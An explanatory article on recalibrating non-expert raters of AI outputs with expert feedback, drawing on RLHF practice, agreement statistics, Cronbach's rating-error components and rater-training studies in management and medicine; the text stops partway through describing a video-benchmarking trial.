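# Can feedback from a few experts recalibrate many non-expert AI raters?

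## Who rates AI outputs, and what it means to recalibrate them

An AI rater is a person who judges the outputs of an AI system, usually by comparing two answers to the same request or by scoring one answer against a list of criteria. Companies that train chatbots and other models pay many thousands of raters and use their judgements to teach the models which answers to give. Most raters are not experts, but the companies can also consult a much smaller group whose judgement they trust more, such as their own researchers, or doctors, lawyers and engineers who work by the hour. Recalibrating the raters means using these experts to bring the raters' judgements closer to the experts' standard.

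The problem is older than AI. Employers have long trained managers to rate staff, examination boards have trained teachers to mark essays, and medical schools have trained examiners to score students' clinical skills. Psychologists have studied that training for decades, and most of what is known about recalibrating raters comes from their work. There is much less research on people who label data for AI, and it is recent.

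### How preference labels are made and used

Raters most often produce preference labels, which record which of two or more outputs the rater judged better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons for collecting comparisons. Nobody can write down what people want from a model as a formula, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label only ranks the answers against each other, so both may be wrong, but a model can still learn from a label that picks the less wrong one.

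In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the company then combines their rankings, for example by majority. Next, it trains a reward model on the rankings to score any output. Finally, it adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Direct methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model on the raters' labels. With either approach, an error that many raters share can reach the final model.

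The arithmetic of the reward model bears on everything that follows. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard public example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each request, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per request. For each pair the reward model r produces one number for the winner and one for the loser, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

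loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 50%; if the first reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding five to every reward would not change the predictions.

Raters often record more than which answer is better. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option, used in early work at Anthropic. The Anthropic researchers still reduced each judgement to a choice between two answers before they trained the reward model. Some projects have raters score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, then pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

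Most buyers get their labels through a vendor. The two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000, which he considers small, runs for six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks on what the trade calls calibration. They narrow down what they want and how to ask for it, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Companies therefore already pay for a kind of recalibration as part of delivery. Very little about this process is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Outsiders also do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI judges, which are models that compare or score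 outputs in place of a person.

### Who the raters and the experts are

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes two tiers of raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that employed about 1,400 raters in the United States for Google's AI products. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's or doctoral degree, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. One of the first super raters, a former elementary school teacher, graded and rewrote the model's answers. A union organiser guessed that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. A freelance journalist whom Nieman Lab interviewed scored chatbot answers against a rubric in half-hour blocks, on a platform where most of her projects paid between $17 and $20 an hour.

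A single project that the company Mercor ran for Meta employed some 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of just over $130 each. Many of these contractors are professionals teaching models their own trade, so the workforce no longer consists entirely of anonymous, low-paid workers.

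At the top of the market, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour in October 2026 for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, an hour of a lawyer's time costs as much as 25 hours of a GlobalLogic generalist's. It would be wasteful to spend that hour on routine labeling if it could instead improve hundreds of labels.

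An expert may know more than a rater about the subject or about the standard to be applied, and these two gaps call for different remedies. A lawyer knows the law, which a rater cannot learn in an afternoon. The OpenAI researchers who hired the InstructGPT contractors had no such advantage in most of the subjects that came up, but they knew what standard they wanted applied, such as how inaccurate a helpful answer could be before raters should prefer another. A standard like this is easier to teach, but it may change. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so even raters perfectly calibrated to the first instruction would have needed recalibrating for the second.

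### What counts as recalibration

Recalibrating raters means moving their judgements toward the reference scores on items they have not seen before. A reference score, which many studies call the "true score", is the score experts have agreed on for an item. The item can be an essay, a video of an employee at work, or a chatbot's answer.

The condition about new items is the most important part of this definition. Suppose an expert tells a rater that an essay deserves a 4, and explains why. If the rater later gives that essay a 4, she may only be remembering the expert's score. If she gives a 4 to a different essay of the same quality, which she would have given a 6 the week before, her standard has changed. Raters who label data for AI almost always see new items, so feedback is useful there only if it changes their standard.

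Recalibrating raters means changing the choices they make. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers use "calibration" in another sense, for how well stated probabilities match outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A rater could meet that test and still be a poor rater. If she says she is 55% sure of every choice and matches the experts on 55% of them, she passes, but her labels are close to coin flips.

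The more damaging confusion is between accuracy and agreement. Accuracy is how closely a rater's judgements match the reference scores, while agreement is how closely raters match one another. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, a study of people who score English tests in the United States, measures accuracy in the usual way, by comparing each rater's scores with the benchmark scores that experts set for the same responses. Agreement is easier to compute and needs no experts, so people often use it in place of accuracy. But ten raters who all prefer the longer answer will agree with one another every time, whatever the experts think of the answers. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how people rate nurses, makes the same point about agreement and reliability measures in general, which quantify consistency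 but cannot by themselves establish that ratings are accurate.

High accuracy does imply agreement between raters. If two raters each match the reference on 90% of two-way choices, they must match each other on at least 80%.

People who build AI systems have used both checks. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists them as separate criteria for screening raters: agreement between raters shows that they are consistent, and agreement with experts is used to decide which to keep. Coyne argues that the choice of check shows whose judgement the raters are meant to represent. Testing raters against the designers' labels makes sense if their job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for.

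InstructGPT is a case of that kind, and its figures, now mainly of historical interest, show how loosely raters' agreement with researchers can be connected to their agreement with one another. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by having them rank answers and flag sensitive content, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on both tasks. The roughly 40 people they hired then agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. One comparison of two small groups is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that selecting people for agreement with the researchers made them agree more with one another. In an earlier project on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, the researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time, give or take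 4 points. A single expert's opinion is thus an unreliable standard, and studies of rater training usually have several experts settle the reference score together.

### Kappa

Raw percentages like these can flatter a rater, because two people who guess will match some of the time. Kappa is the most common correction. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula:

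kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that the two people disagree systematically. Suppose an expert and a rater each read the same 100 answers and mark every one as harmful or harmless, with these invented results:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
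| Rater: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater: harmless | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The rater and the expert match on 90 answers out of 100, and each marks 10% of answers as harmful. If they did so at random, both would say "harmful" on 1% of answers (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say "harmless" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The rater missed half of the answers the expert thought harmful, which is easier to see from kappa than from the percentage. A rater who marked everything harmless would also match the expert on 90 answers, but her kappa would be 0.

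The same kappa formula can measure agreement between two raters or a rater's accuracy against the reference scores, so readers have to check which one a given kappa describes. When raters choose between two answers, with each side winning about half the time and no ties, chance agreement is 50%. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

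### Four ways for a rater to be wrong

Kappa suits choices and categories. When raters give numerical scores, James notes, two raters' scores can rise and fall in perfect step even though one rater always scores lower. Whether that counts as agreement depends on what the scores are for.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach worked out the general answer in the 1950s. Later researchers cite his 1955 paper, but his technical report *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) already contains the complete argument. It concerns studies in which one person predicts how another will fill in a questionnaire. The investigators added up the prediction errors, called the total a measure of empathy, and correlated it with other variables. Cronbach showed algebraically that the total combines four separate quantities, and that a person could do well on one while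 doing badly on another.

His division also applies to ratings if we replace the people being judged with answers and the questionnaire's questions with criteria. In the invented example below, experts and four raters score two chatbot answers, A and B, for correctness and clarity on a ten-point scale.

| | A, correctness | A, clarity | B, correctness | B, clarity | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
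| Reference score | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Karl | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Ines | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Paul | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The four raters make quite different mistakes, but each is off by exactly one point on every score. A measure that only added up the sizes of their errors would therefore rank them equally.

Ruth scores everything a point lower than the experts do. Her error is in elevation, the overall level of her scores, commonly called severity. Karl's overall average of 6 matches the experts', but he puts B a point above A where they put A a point above B. Cronbach called this component differential elevation. Ines gets the overall level right and prefers A by the right margin, but she thinks these answers are on the whole clearer than they are correct, and the experts think the reverse. Her error is in stereotype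 accuracy, which means knowing the typical profile of scores across the criteria and has nothing to do with prejudice. Paul has the right overall level, the right average for each answer and the right average for each criterion, but he misjudges which answer is strong on which criterion. He gives B the higher mark for correctness, where the experts gave it to A. His error is in differential accuracy in Cronbach's strict sense. Later writers often use the term more loosely, for how well a rater gets the differences between items right once severity is set aside, and in that sense Karl fails too.

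Real raters' errors combine all four components. These sum exactly to a rater's squared error, so a researcher with enough reference scores can work out how much each one contributes.

Now suppose the company wants only a preference label for the pair. Ruth picks A, as the experts do, because taking one point off both answers doesn't change the gap between them: (A − 1) − (B − 1) = A − B. Her label would also stay the same if she took off two points or added one. Ines picks A as well, because her mistakes about correctness and clarity affect both answers equally. Karl wrongly picks B. Paul picks A when asked which answer is better overall, but B when asked which is more correct. Training that corrected Ruth's severity would make each of her scores more accurate by one point but wouldn't change any of her labels.

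Cronbach also observed that asking people for ranks instead of scores removes differences in both elevation and dispersion, which is how widely a person spreads their scores. Dispersion is a second source of misleading results in the older research. Cronbach's algebra shows that a rater who cannot tell good answers from bad should score everything close to the middle to reduce her squared error. Doing so brings her closer to the reference scores but makes her no better at picking the winner of a pair.

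Severity cancels when the same person judges both answers, but it may not when different people do. If Ruth scores answer A and an accurate rater scores answer B, the averages come out at 5.5 each, even though A is clearly better. Projects that collect separate scores from different people and build pairs afterwards run this risk. Severity also matters when a score has to meet a threshold, as when raters decide whether an answer is harmful enough to flag or good enough to pass. And on a short scale, a very severe rater may give two bad answers the lowest mark even if one is worse than the other.

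Errors like Karl's are well known in labelling. Lambert lists several biases found in preference data: favouring longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, answers that flatter the user, and answers that merely open well. An extra point for length goes only to the long answer, so it does not cancel, and a reward model trained on such labels will learn to reward length.

Some old evidence suggests that a little expert information can improve how raters order items as well as the overall level of their ratings. Cronbach describes a study by Lorge and Diamond, who asked people to estimate what share of a population would pass various test questions. The worst judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the true pass rates, and the best judges' 0.73. After the experimenters told everyone the actual difficulty of a few questions, the worst judges' correlation rose to 0.73 and the best judges' only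 to 0.77. Overall level doesn't affect a correlation, so the worst judges had become better at telling easy questions from hard ones, as well as moving closer to the right part of the scale. Unlike much of what AI raters judge, however, this task had objectively right answers.

When researchers report that training made raters more accurate, the raters may have become less severe, or they may have started ranking the items better. Ranking is nearly all that matters for preference labels, but many studies used measures that combine the two.

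### The kinds of training, and four views of what they achieve

Researchers who study rater training usually distinguish four kinds. Rater error training warns raters about common faults, such as leniency or letting one good impression colour every score. Performance dimension training teaches them the criteria before they start to judge. Frame-of-reference training teaches them what each level of quality looks like, then has them score examples and hear the reference scores and the reasons for them. Behavioural observation training teaches raters to notice, record and recall what someone did before judging it.

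People who have looked at this evidence or who run labelling projects hold four different views. Some think a short expert-led course with examples and feedback brings novices close to the experts' standard. Others think such training often changes how strictly people score more than how well they tell good work from bad. A third group would leave the raters as they are and have the experts correct doubtful labels or teach a model to judge. A fourth group thinks agreement with a few experts is the wrong goal, since the experts may be mistaken or may have no special claim to decide what a good answer is.

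## The view that short expert-led training brings novices close to experts

People who expect a lot from a short course think novices mainly lack a shared scoring standard. Most adults can see that one manager listened to his employee and another talked over hers, but they differ in how they turn what they see into a score. One rater gives a polite but vague manager 4 out of 5 because nobody got upset, while another gives him 2 because he decided nothing. Each rater may not know that the other uses a different standard. If these private standards make up most of the gap between novices and experts, closing it shouldn't take years, because the experts only have to show the novices what each score looks like.

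Experienced people also have their own standards. According to the 2017 *Guidelines* on observing medical trainees, supervisors who watch the same consultation attend to different parts of it and apply different criteria, often drawn from their own training and years of practice. Experience alone evidently doesn't produce a common standard, so there is a case for teaching one directly.

### From warnings to standards

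Frame-of-reference training grew out of disappointment with rater error training, in which trainers show how common errors affect a set of scores. These errors include leniency, central tendency (scoring everyone near the middle) and halo (letting one impression influence every score). In *Rater Training in Medical Education*, Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020) give the example of telling raters to look for both good and bad features and to avoid forming an overall impression.

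This training often changes the pattern of a rater's scores, as intended, but scores with a healthier-looking pattern can be less accurate. For example, an employee who is excellent at all five parts of her job should get five fives. Those scores look exactly like halo, so a rater who has just heard a lecture on halo may mark her down on something. Gorman's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, reviews the early studies and reports that error training reduced leniency and halo but also made ratings less accurate.

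In *Strategies in Rater Training* (1981), Bernardin and Buckley proposed the alternative of teaching raters what each score means instead of which patterns to avoid. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud describe the original programme in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019). Trainees used job descriptions to work out what a job required, rated a fictitious employee and justified their ratings. The trainer then gave them the correct ratings, and the group debated why its own ratings differed. Bernardin and Buckley thought that people with the most idiosyncratic standards would benefit most.

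In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, "accuracy training" (a forerunner of today's frame-of-reference training), both or neither, and then had them rate people on video. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy, and people who took both courses rated less accurately than those who took only accuracy training. Whether combining them does harm may depend on how trainers do it, since Rosales Sánchez and colleagues later found no harm from a course that combined all four kinds of training.

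### Inside a 45-minute course

Most later experiments follow a procedure that Pulakos published in the 1980s. Gorman's version prepared students to rate executives on an MBA programme, whom the students watched on video as they played a manager meeting a subordinate. The students scored each executive on analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and sensitivity, using a scale from 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (exceptional). They came in groups of three to ten, and the course went like this:

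1. The trainer handed out the rating form and read aloud the definition of each dimension and the labels on the scale.
2. The trainer read out examples of behaviour and asked which dimension each one belonged to. Asking the employee for his views, for instance, counted as leadership.
3. The trainer described what different levels looked like on each dimension, such as how behaviour worth a 2 differed from behaviour worth a 4.
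4. The students sorted a further list of behaviours, similar to those in the videos, and the trainer told them the right dimension for each and whether it was weak or effective.
5. Everyone watched a practice video of an executive who did some things well and others badly, and scored it.
6. The trainer collected the scores and wrote them on a board, and the group discussed them.
7. The trainer gave the reference score for each dimension and explained why the executive deserved it.

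The experts in this case were three graduate students in industrial psychology who had trained as assessors. They scored every video separately, then met and agreed on one set of scores. Expert time is scarce, but the course uses very little of it, because a trainer can repeat the session for any number of groups once the experts have scored the videos and written down their reasons.

Steps 6 and 7 are similar but serve different purposes. *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues* (Baker and Dismukes, 2002) discusses the instructors who grade airline crews in simulators. Several airlines already had these instructors rate the same videos, compare scores and discuss the differences. Baker and Dismukes considered it crucial to compare each instructor's scores with scores that experts had agreed on beforehand. Instructors who compare scores only within their own class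 may agree on the wrong standard, and different classes may agree on different standards. A calibration session for AI raters that stops at step 6 has the same weakness. Researchers have not settled how much of the benefit comes from feedback rather than practice.

Performance dimension training covers roughly the first two steps. Raters get a definition and example behaviours for each criterion, and some trainers have them help design or revise the rating form. The training is meant to help raters judge each criterion separately, so that a manager doesn't get high marks for analysis just for being charming. Raters with only this training know what "decisiveness" covers but haven't been told how much of it earns a 4.

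Behavioural observation training is based on another theory, that watching and judging are separate processes and that many bad ratings come from people who missed or misremembered what happened. Raters therefore practise taking notes or keeping a diary. They also learn not to rely on a single source or on what they heard beforehand, and to separate what someone did ("he interrupted her three times") from what they infer from it ("he doesn't respect her").

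Researchers test observation training by asking people what they saw. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues showed students an 18-minute film about a disrupted flight, then gave them a list of 155 events, 40 of which had not happened. Scores rose each time the students took the test, but they rose just as much among students who had received no training. Observation training may help more when combined with other training. In *Frame of reference rater training issues* (2003), Roch and O'Sullivan found that frame-of-reference training increased the number of behaviours people recalled but not necessarily the quality of their recall, which improved when observation training was added.

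In practice, trainers often combine these kinds of training. In *Enhancing Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety Performance* (2025), twelve health workers trained to score videos of medical teams by spending 10 minutes on common errors, 40 minutes on the criteria and 60 minutes in a frame-of-reference discussion.

### How much accuracy improves

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted the research into these four kinds and combined the results of 29 studies. They reported effects as d, the difference between the average trained and average untrained rater, divided by the typical spread among raters. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the figures for frame-of-reference training with more than four times as many studies.

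| Kind of training | What it is meant to change | Combined results |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Leniency, halo and bunched scores | Less halo and leniency |
| Performance dimension | Knowledge of the criteria | Less halo |
| Behavioural observation | Noticing and recall | Rating accuracy, d = 0.77; accuracy of observation, d = 0.49 |
| Frame-of-reference | The standard for each score | Rating accuracy, d = 0.83 in 1994 and 0.50 in 2012 |

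If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, the older estimate (d = 0.83) means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, and the newer one (d = 0.50) means about 69%. If we pick one trained and one untrained rater at random, the trained one will be more accurate about 72% of the time on the older estimate and 64% on the newer one. If training had no effect, the trained rater would be more accurate 50% of the time.

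The newer estimate is safer to plan with because it rests on far more research. Roch and colleagues suggested that the drop might come from differences in sample size, the number of effects combined and how the studies measured accuracy. Observation training, at 0.77, looks almost as good as the best result for frame-of-reference training, but few researchers have studied it, and one of the better-known experiments was inconclusive.

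The most useful finding in the 2012 review for preference labels is that training produced the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy and in the accuracy of what raters reported about behaviour. To compute Borman's measure, a researcher correlates the rater's scores with the reference scores across all the people rated, separately for each criterion, and averages the results. Correlations ignore severity, so Ruth from the earlier example would get a perfect result and Karl, who put the worse answer first, would get the worst possible one. If training helps most on this measure, trained raters are getting better at putting people in the right order, and that skill carries over to choosing between two answers.

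Almost all of these studies treat the experts' scores as the truth. Tsai, Wee and Koh (2019), in *Restructured frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy*, also checked ratings against the objective performance of the people being rated. In two of their studies, raters who took a restructured course tracked objective performance more closely than raters who took the typical one. A short course can therefore probably do better than the usual 45-minute one.

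### A shared picture of good and bad

Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, suggested that these gains come from a shared schema, a mental picture of good and bad performance that trainees learn and then use to sort and remember what they see. If he is right, training should bring novices' schemas closer to the experts', and the novices whose schemas end up closest should rate most accurately.

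Gorman tested both predictions on 144 students, and Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, published the work in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. A random half took the course above. The others heard the definitions of the five dimensions and watched a general video about appraising staff, which also took about 45 minutes. All of them then rated four executives, two of them strong and two weak. Averaging Gorman's results over the five dimensions gives these scores:

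| Executive | Experts | Trained students | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong woman | 3.82 | 3.76 | 3.35 |
| Weak woman | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.24 |
| Strong man | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Weak man | 2.86 | 2.38 | 2.90 |

The experts rated the strong executives a little under one point above the weak ones. The gap was about one point for trained students and less than half a point for untrained students. The effect of training was clearest for the two women, whom untrained students rated almost equally, while trained students saw most of the difference that the experts did. Trained students overcorrected on the weak man, rating him half a point too low.

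Trained students also differed less from one another. The standard deviation on a typical score was about 0.7 among them and 1.0 among untrained students, which fits the idea that the course replaces private standards. Accuracy improved on all four of Cronbach's components and on Borman's measure. Converted back into an ordinary correlation, Borman's measure was about 0.79 for trained students and 0.41 for untrained ones. The difference is a d of roughly 1.3, well above the average in either review, although each correlation covers only four executives.

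Gorman measured the students' mental pictures by having them rate the similarity of every pair among 15 behaviours (105 pairs), before and after training. The three experts also rated every pair. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, turns such ratings into a map on which similar behaviours lie close together. Gorman calculated how well one map could fit both a student's ratings and the experts', with 1 being a perfect fit. The fit rose from 0.87 to 0.90 for trained students and stayed at 0.87 for the others.

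Training therefore shifted the students' picture towards the experts', but not far, and it had been close to begin with. Students whose picture fit the experts' better also rated more accurately, though the strongest of these correlations was only 0.31. After Gorman controlled for scores on a simple quiz about which behaviour belongs to which dimension, the fit explained a further 5% of the variation in Borman's measure, 3% for elevation, and no reliable amount for the other three measures. His experiment is much better evidence that the course works than that it works through a shared picture.

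Researchers later pooled the data from these 144 students with data from three similar experiments, for a total of 471 people at three American universities. The pooled analysis covered two videos, one of a strong executive and one of a weak one. Among trained students, the difference between the two executives accounted for 55% of the variation in scores, compared with 34% among untrained students, whose scores depended more on who was rating. The university where students took the course made almost no difference, even though the trainers also differed. This is encouraging for a company that wants many trainers to deliver the same session.

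Trained and untrained students gave the strong executive similar scores, but trained students scored the weak one lower on most dimensions. The researchers concluded that training helps most with recognising poor performance, and suggested that courses include more examples of it. The data probably do not support this conclusion. Judging by their reference scores, the two executives were the weak man and the strong man in the table above. In Gorman's share of the data, untrained students' average score for the weak man was almost exactly right, while trained students scored him too low, so the trained students' scores were not closer to the experts'. The pooled analysis also left out the strong woman, whose average score training had corrected most.

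### From the laboratory to working raters

The main objection to this evidence is that most of the raters were students who judged a few videos shortly after the lesson. In Gorman's experiment, 77% of the raters had never rated anyone's work before. Participants practised by rating one executive, then rated four more in the same role play during the same session. Someone who has just been told what a 2 and a 4 look like can apply that for an hour without permanently changing her standard. The scores also had no consequences, and nobody had to produce hundreds of them.

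Defenders can point to some results from outside these conditions. Roch and O'Sullivan still found an effect when raters waited two weeks between the training and the rating, though this doesn't show how much longer it lasts. In *Using Web-Based Frame-of-Reference Training to Decrease Biases in Personality-Based Job Analysis*, Aguinis, Mazurkiewicz and Heggestad (2009) moved the course online for a field experiment on how people rate the personality traits that a job requires. The online format is relevant to AI raters because many of them work from home. In *Frame-of-Reference Training Effectiveness*, Dierdorff, Surface and Brown (2010) followed trainees in the field and used professional certification as an outcome. They found that trainees who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent did worse, unless they were confident that they could learn. Because the study concerns who gains most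 from the course, it is weaker evidence on how much accuracy the course adds.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested their courses on 85 students and then on 42 employees with an average age of 44, most of them managers or professionals. Everyone watched a video of an office worker and rated his task performance on a nine-point scale. Among the students, both the frame-of-reference course and the course that combined all four kinds brought these ratings closer to the experts'. Among the employees, the average distance from the experts' score fell from 1.0 to 0.6 after frame-of-reference training, from 0.7 to 0.4 after the combined course, and from 1.1 to 0.9 with no training. Only the combined course did reliably better than no training, but with 13 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the frame-of-reference course alone.

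The most discouraging results come from medicine. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies that trained practising doctors to assess trainees, and only four reported an improvement. None of the four studies of surgical skills did. Many of the 14 were small, and the best of them found a benefit, but it used a four-day workshop. *Workplace-based assessment* (2012) attributes such poor results to courses that teach doctors how to use a form but ignore their existing ideas about good performance. These doctors were also not novices and had had years to settle into their own standards, so the results may not apply to AI raters who are new to the work. They do suggest that a short course will help professionals who label in their own field less than it helps novices.

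Language test markers are a closer match for new AI raters, because they are often newcomers who score large amounts of real work. Sara Weigle's *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects* (1998) followed eight new and eight experienced markers of an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the new markers were harsher and less consistent than the experienced markers. Afterwards the two groups were much more alike, although individual markers still differed in severity.

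Gad Lim's 2011 study, *The Development and Maintenance of Rating Quality in Performance Writing Assessment*, tracked new and experienced markers of a University of Michigan English test for 12 to 21 months. New markers whose marking was out of line at first improved quickly and then kept up the standard. These markers were doing their ordinary job, so the complaint about students and videos doesn't apply. But they kept marking throughout the study, so their improvement may be due as much to months of practice as to their initial training.

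## The view that training often changes strictness more than accuracy

The people who doubt short courses mostly study examiners in medicine and the other health professions. Much of their evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in which students move between stations and do one task at each, such as examining a patient or explaining a treatment to an actor. An examiner, usually a doctor, watches for several minutes and gives a score. Courses much like the one Gorman gave his students have had small or inconsistent effects on these examiners, even though training should be easy when every student at a station does the same task, the examiners have a marking scheme, and the organisers know in advance who will score which station. Several teams found that training made examiners stricter, but few found that it made them better at telling a good student from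 a weak one.

### Twenty studies of clinical examiners

Thampy, Callanan and colleagues reviewed this research in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (June 2026). They searched four databases for papers in English that evaluated a way of preparing examiners in any health profession, and two reviewers checked each paper independently. Twenty studies qualified, the oldest from 1980. In thirteen of them, examiners prepared for the particular station they were about to score, usually with videos, scoring practice and a group discussion.

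The results are inconsistent. In one study, 171 people attended a one-hour lecture and scored a single video, and 80% came close to the target score. In another, a session of the same length did not make people more accurate. In a third, examiners who took a three-hour workshop spread their scores more widely and failed more students than their untrained colleagues did. Longer courses did not reliably do better than shorter ones.

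Many of these studies could not have shown whether training improves accuracy. The 80% figure comes from a study with no untrained group, so its participants might have scored just as well without the lecture. Other researchers only asked examiners whether they felt more confident, or checked whether they agreed with one another. Going by the review's descriptions, only three of the twenty studies compared trained and untrained examiners against scores set by experts. Two of the three found no overall gain, and both are described below. The third, *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023), found that an online course helped physical therapists who had scored inaccurately beforehand but not those who were already accurate.

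Thampy and colleagues conclude that medical schools risk calibrating their examiners just because people expect it and it sounds sensible. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and they accept that poor research could explain some of the poor results. The 2017 *Guidelines* on observing medical trainees give training a "moderate" recommendation and list how best to do it as an open question.

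### Right on average, wrong about individual students

One study in the review, by Pell and colleagues (2008), compared the marks that trained and untrained examiners gave in a 12-station medical examination. In the half-day training, examiners discussed live and recorded performances until they reached a consensus. Thampy and colleagues report that the untrained examiners gave higher marks. The two groups' marks varied by about the same amount, so they differed mainly in level. Without reference scores, nobody can say which group was right. The researchers also used existing marks, so the examiners who took the training may already have been stricter.

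*Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy* (Weitz, Vinzentius and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised experiment in a real examination at a German medical school. Twenty-one doctors graded 242 third-year students, who each had ten minutes to give a healthy volunteer a head-to-toe physical examination. A few days earlier, 11 of the doctors, chosen at random, had taken a 90-minute course. They watched four videos of students at different levels, graded each one on seven dimensions and read their grades aloud. Those whose grades diverged most had to justify them, and the trainer then pointed out the faults in each video. After the examination, three observers who didn't know which doctors had taken the course graded recordings of 218 students. The median of their three grades served as the reference.

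The best German grade is 1. The trained doctors' median grade was 2, the same as the reference, while the untrained doctors' was a slightly more generous 2+. The course therefore seems to have corrected the doctors' overall leniency, but it did not bring their grades for individual students closer to the reference grades.

Training can correct a rater's average strictness without making her individual grades more accurate. For example, an examiner might give every student half a grade too much before a course, then give some students half a grade too much and others half a grade too little after it. Her average would be right, but each grade would be as far off as before, and she would now rank some students in the wrong order. A rater's overall strictness doesn't affect which of two answers she prefers, so a company that buys preference labels would gain nothing from such a change and could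 get more wrong labels.

Weaknesses in the experiment make its result less damning. Two of the three observers were fifth-year students, who agreed closely with each other but less well with the third, a faculty member. Only 30% of the faculty member's grades matched the reference, so the doctors were compared mainly with students. The course also differed from the one described earlier. Weitz and colleagues mention feedback on the faults in each video but don't mention telling the doctors the correct grade. The doctors practised giving seven separate grades, but the examination required one overall grade.

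Other experiments had similarly disappointing results. Weitz and colleagues describe a four-day course that Holmboe and colleagues tested in 2004. Eight months later the trained doctors were stricter, but both the trained and untrained groups were already good at telling three levels of competence apart before the course, so there was little to improve. Cook and colleagues tried a shorter version in 2009 and found no effect on accuracy. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none before they scored trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The trained surgeons' results were better, but not by enough to rule out chance.

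### The largest trial

Showing examiners a particular task just before they start might help if they forget a general course or can't apply it to that task. *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 171 doctors from 12 British medical schools. In video-based benchmarking, examiners score recordings of the station they are about to examine and then see an expert panel's scores and reasons. At the station in this trial, students discussed asthma treatment with a patient. Examiners scored five aspects of the performance and gave an overall grade, for a total of 6 to 27 points. The overall grade also decided whether the student passed.

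The panel consisted of 11 senior examiners from nine medical schools. They scored the videos separately, discussed their reasons and then scored them again, and the average became the reference score. Of the 171 doctors, 87 were chosen at random to start with two benchmark videos, one of an excellent performance and one of a borderline one. They scored each video, then read the panel's score and an explanation, and finished with a ten-minute group discussion, which brought the total time to about 35 minutes. They then scored two new test videos, one of a good student and one of a borderline student whom the panel had failed. The other 84 doctors scored the test videos first and saw the benchmarks afterwards.

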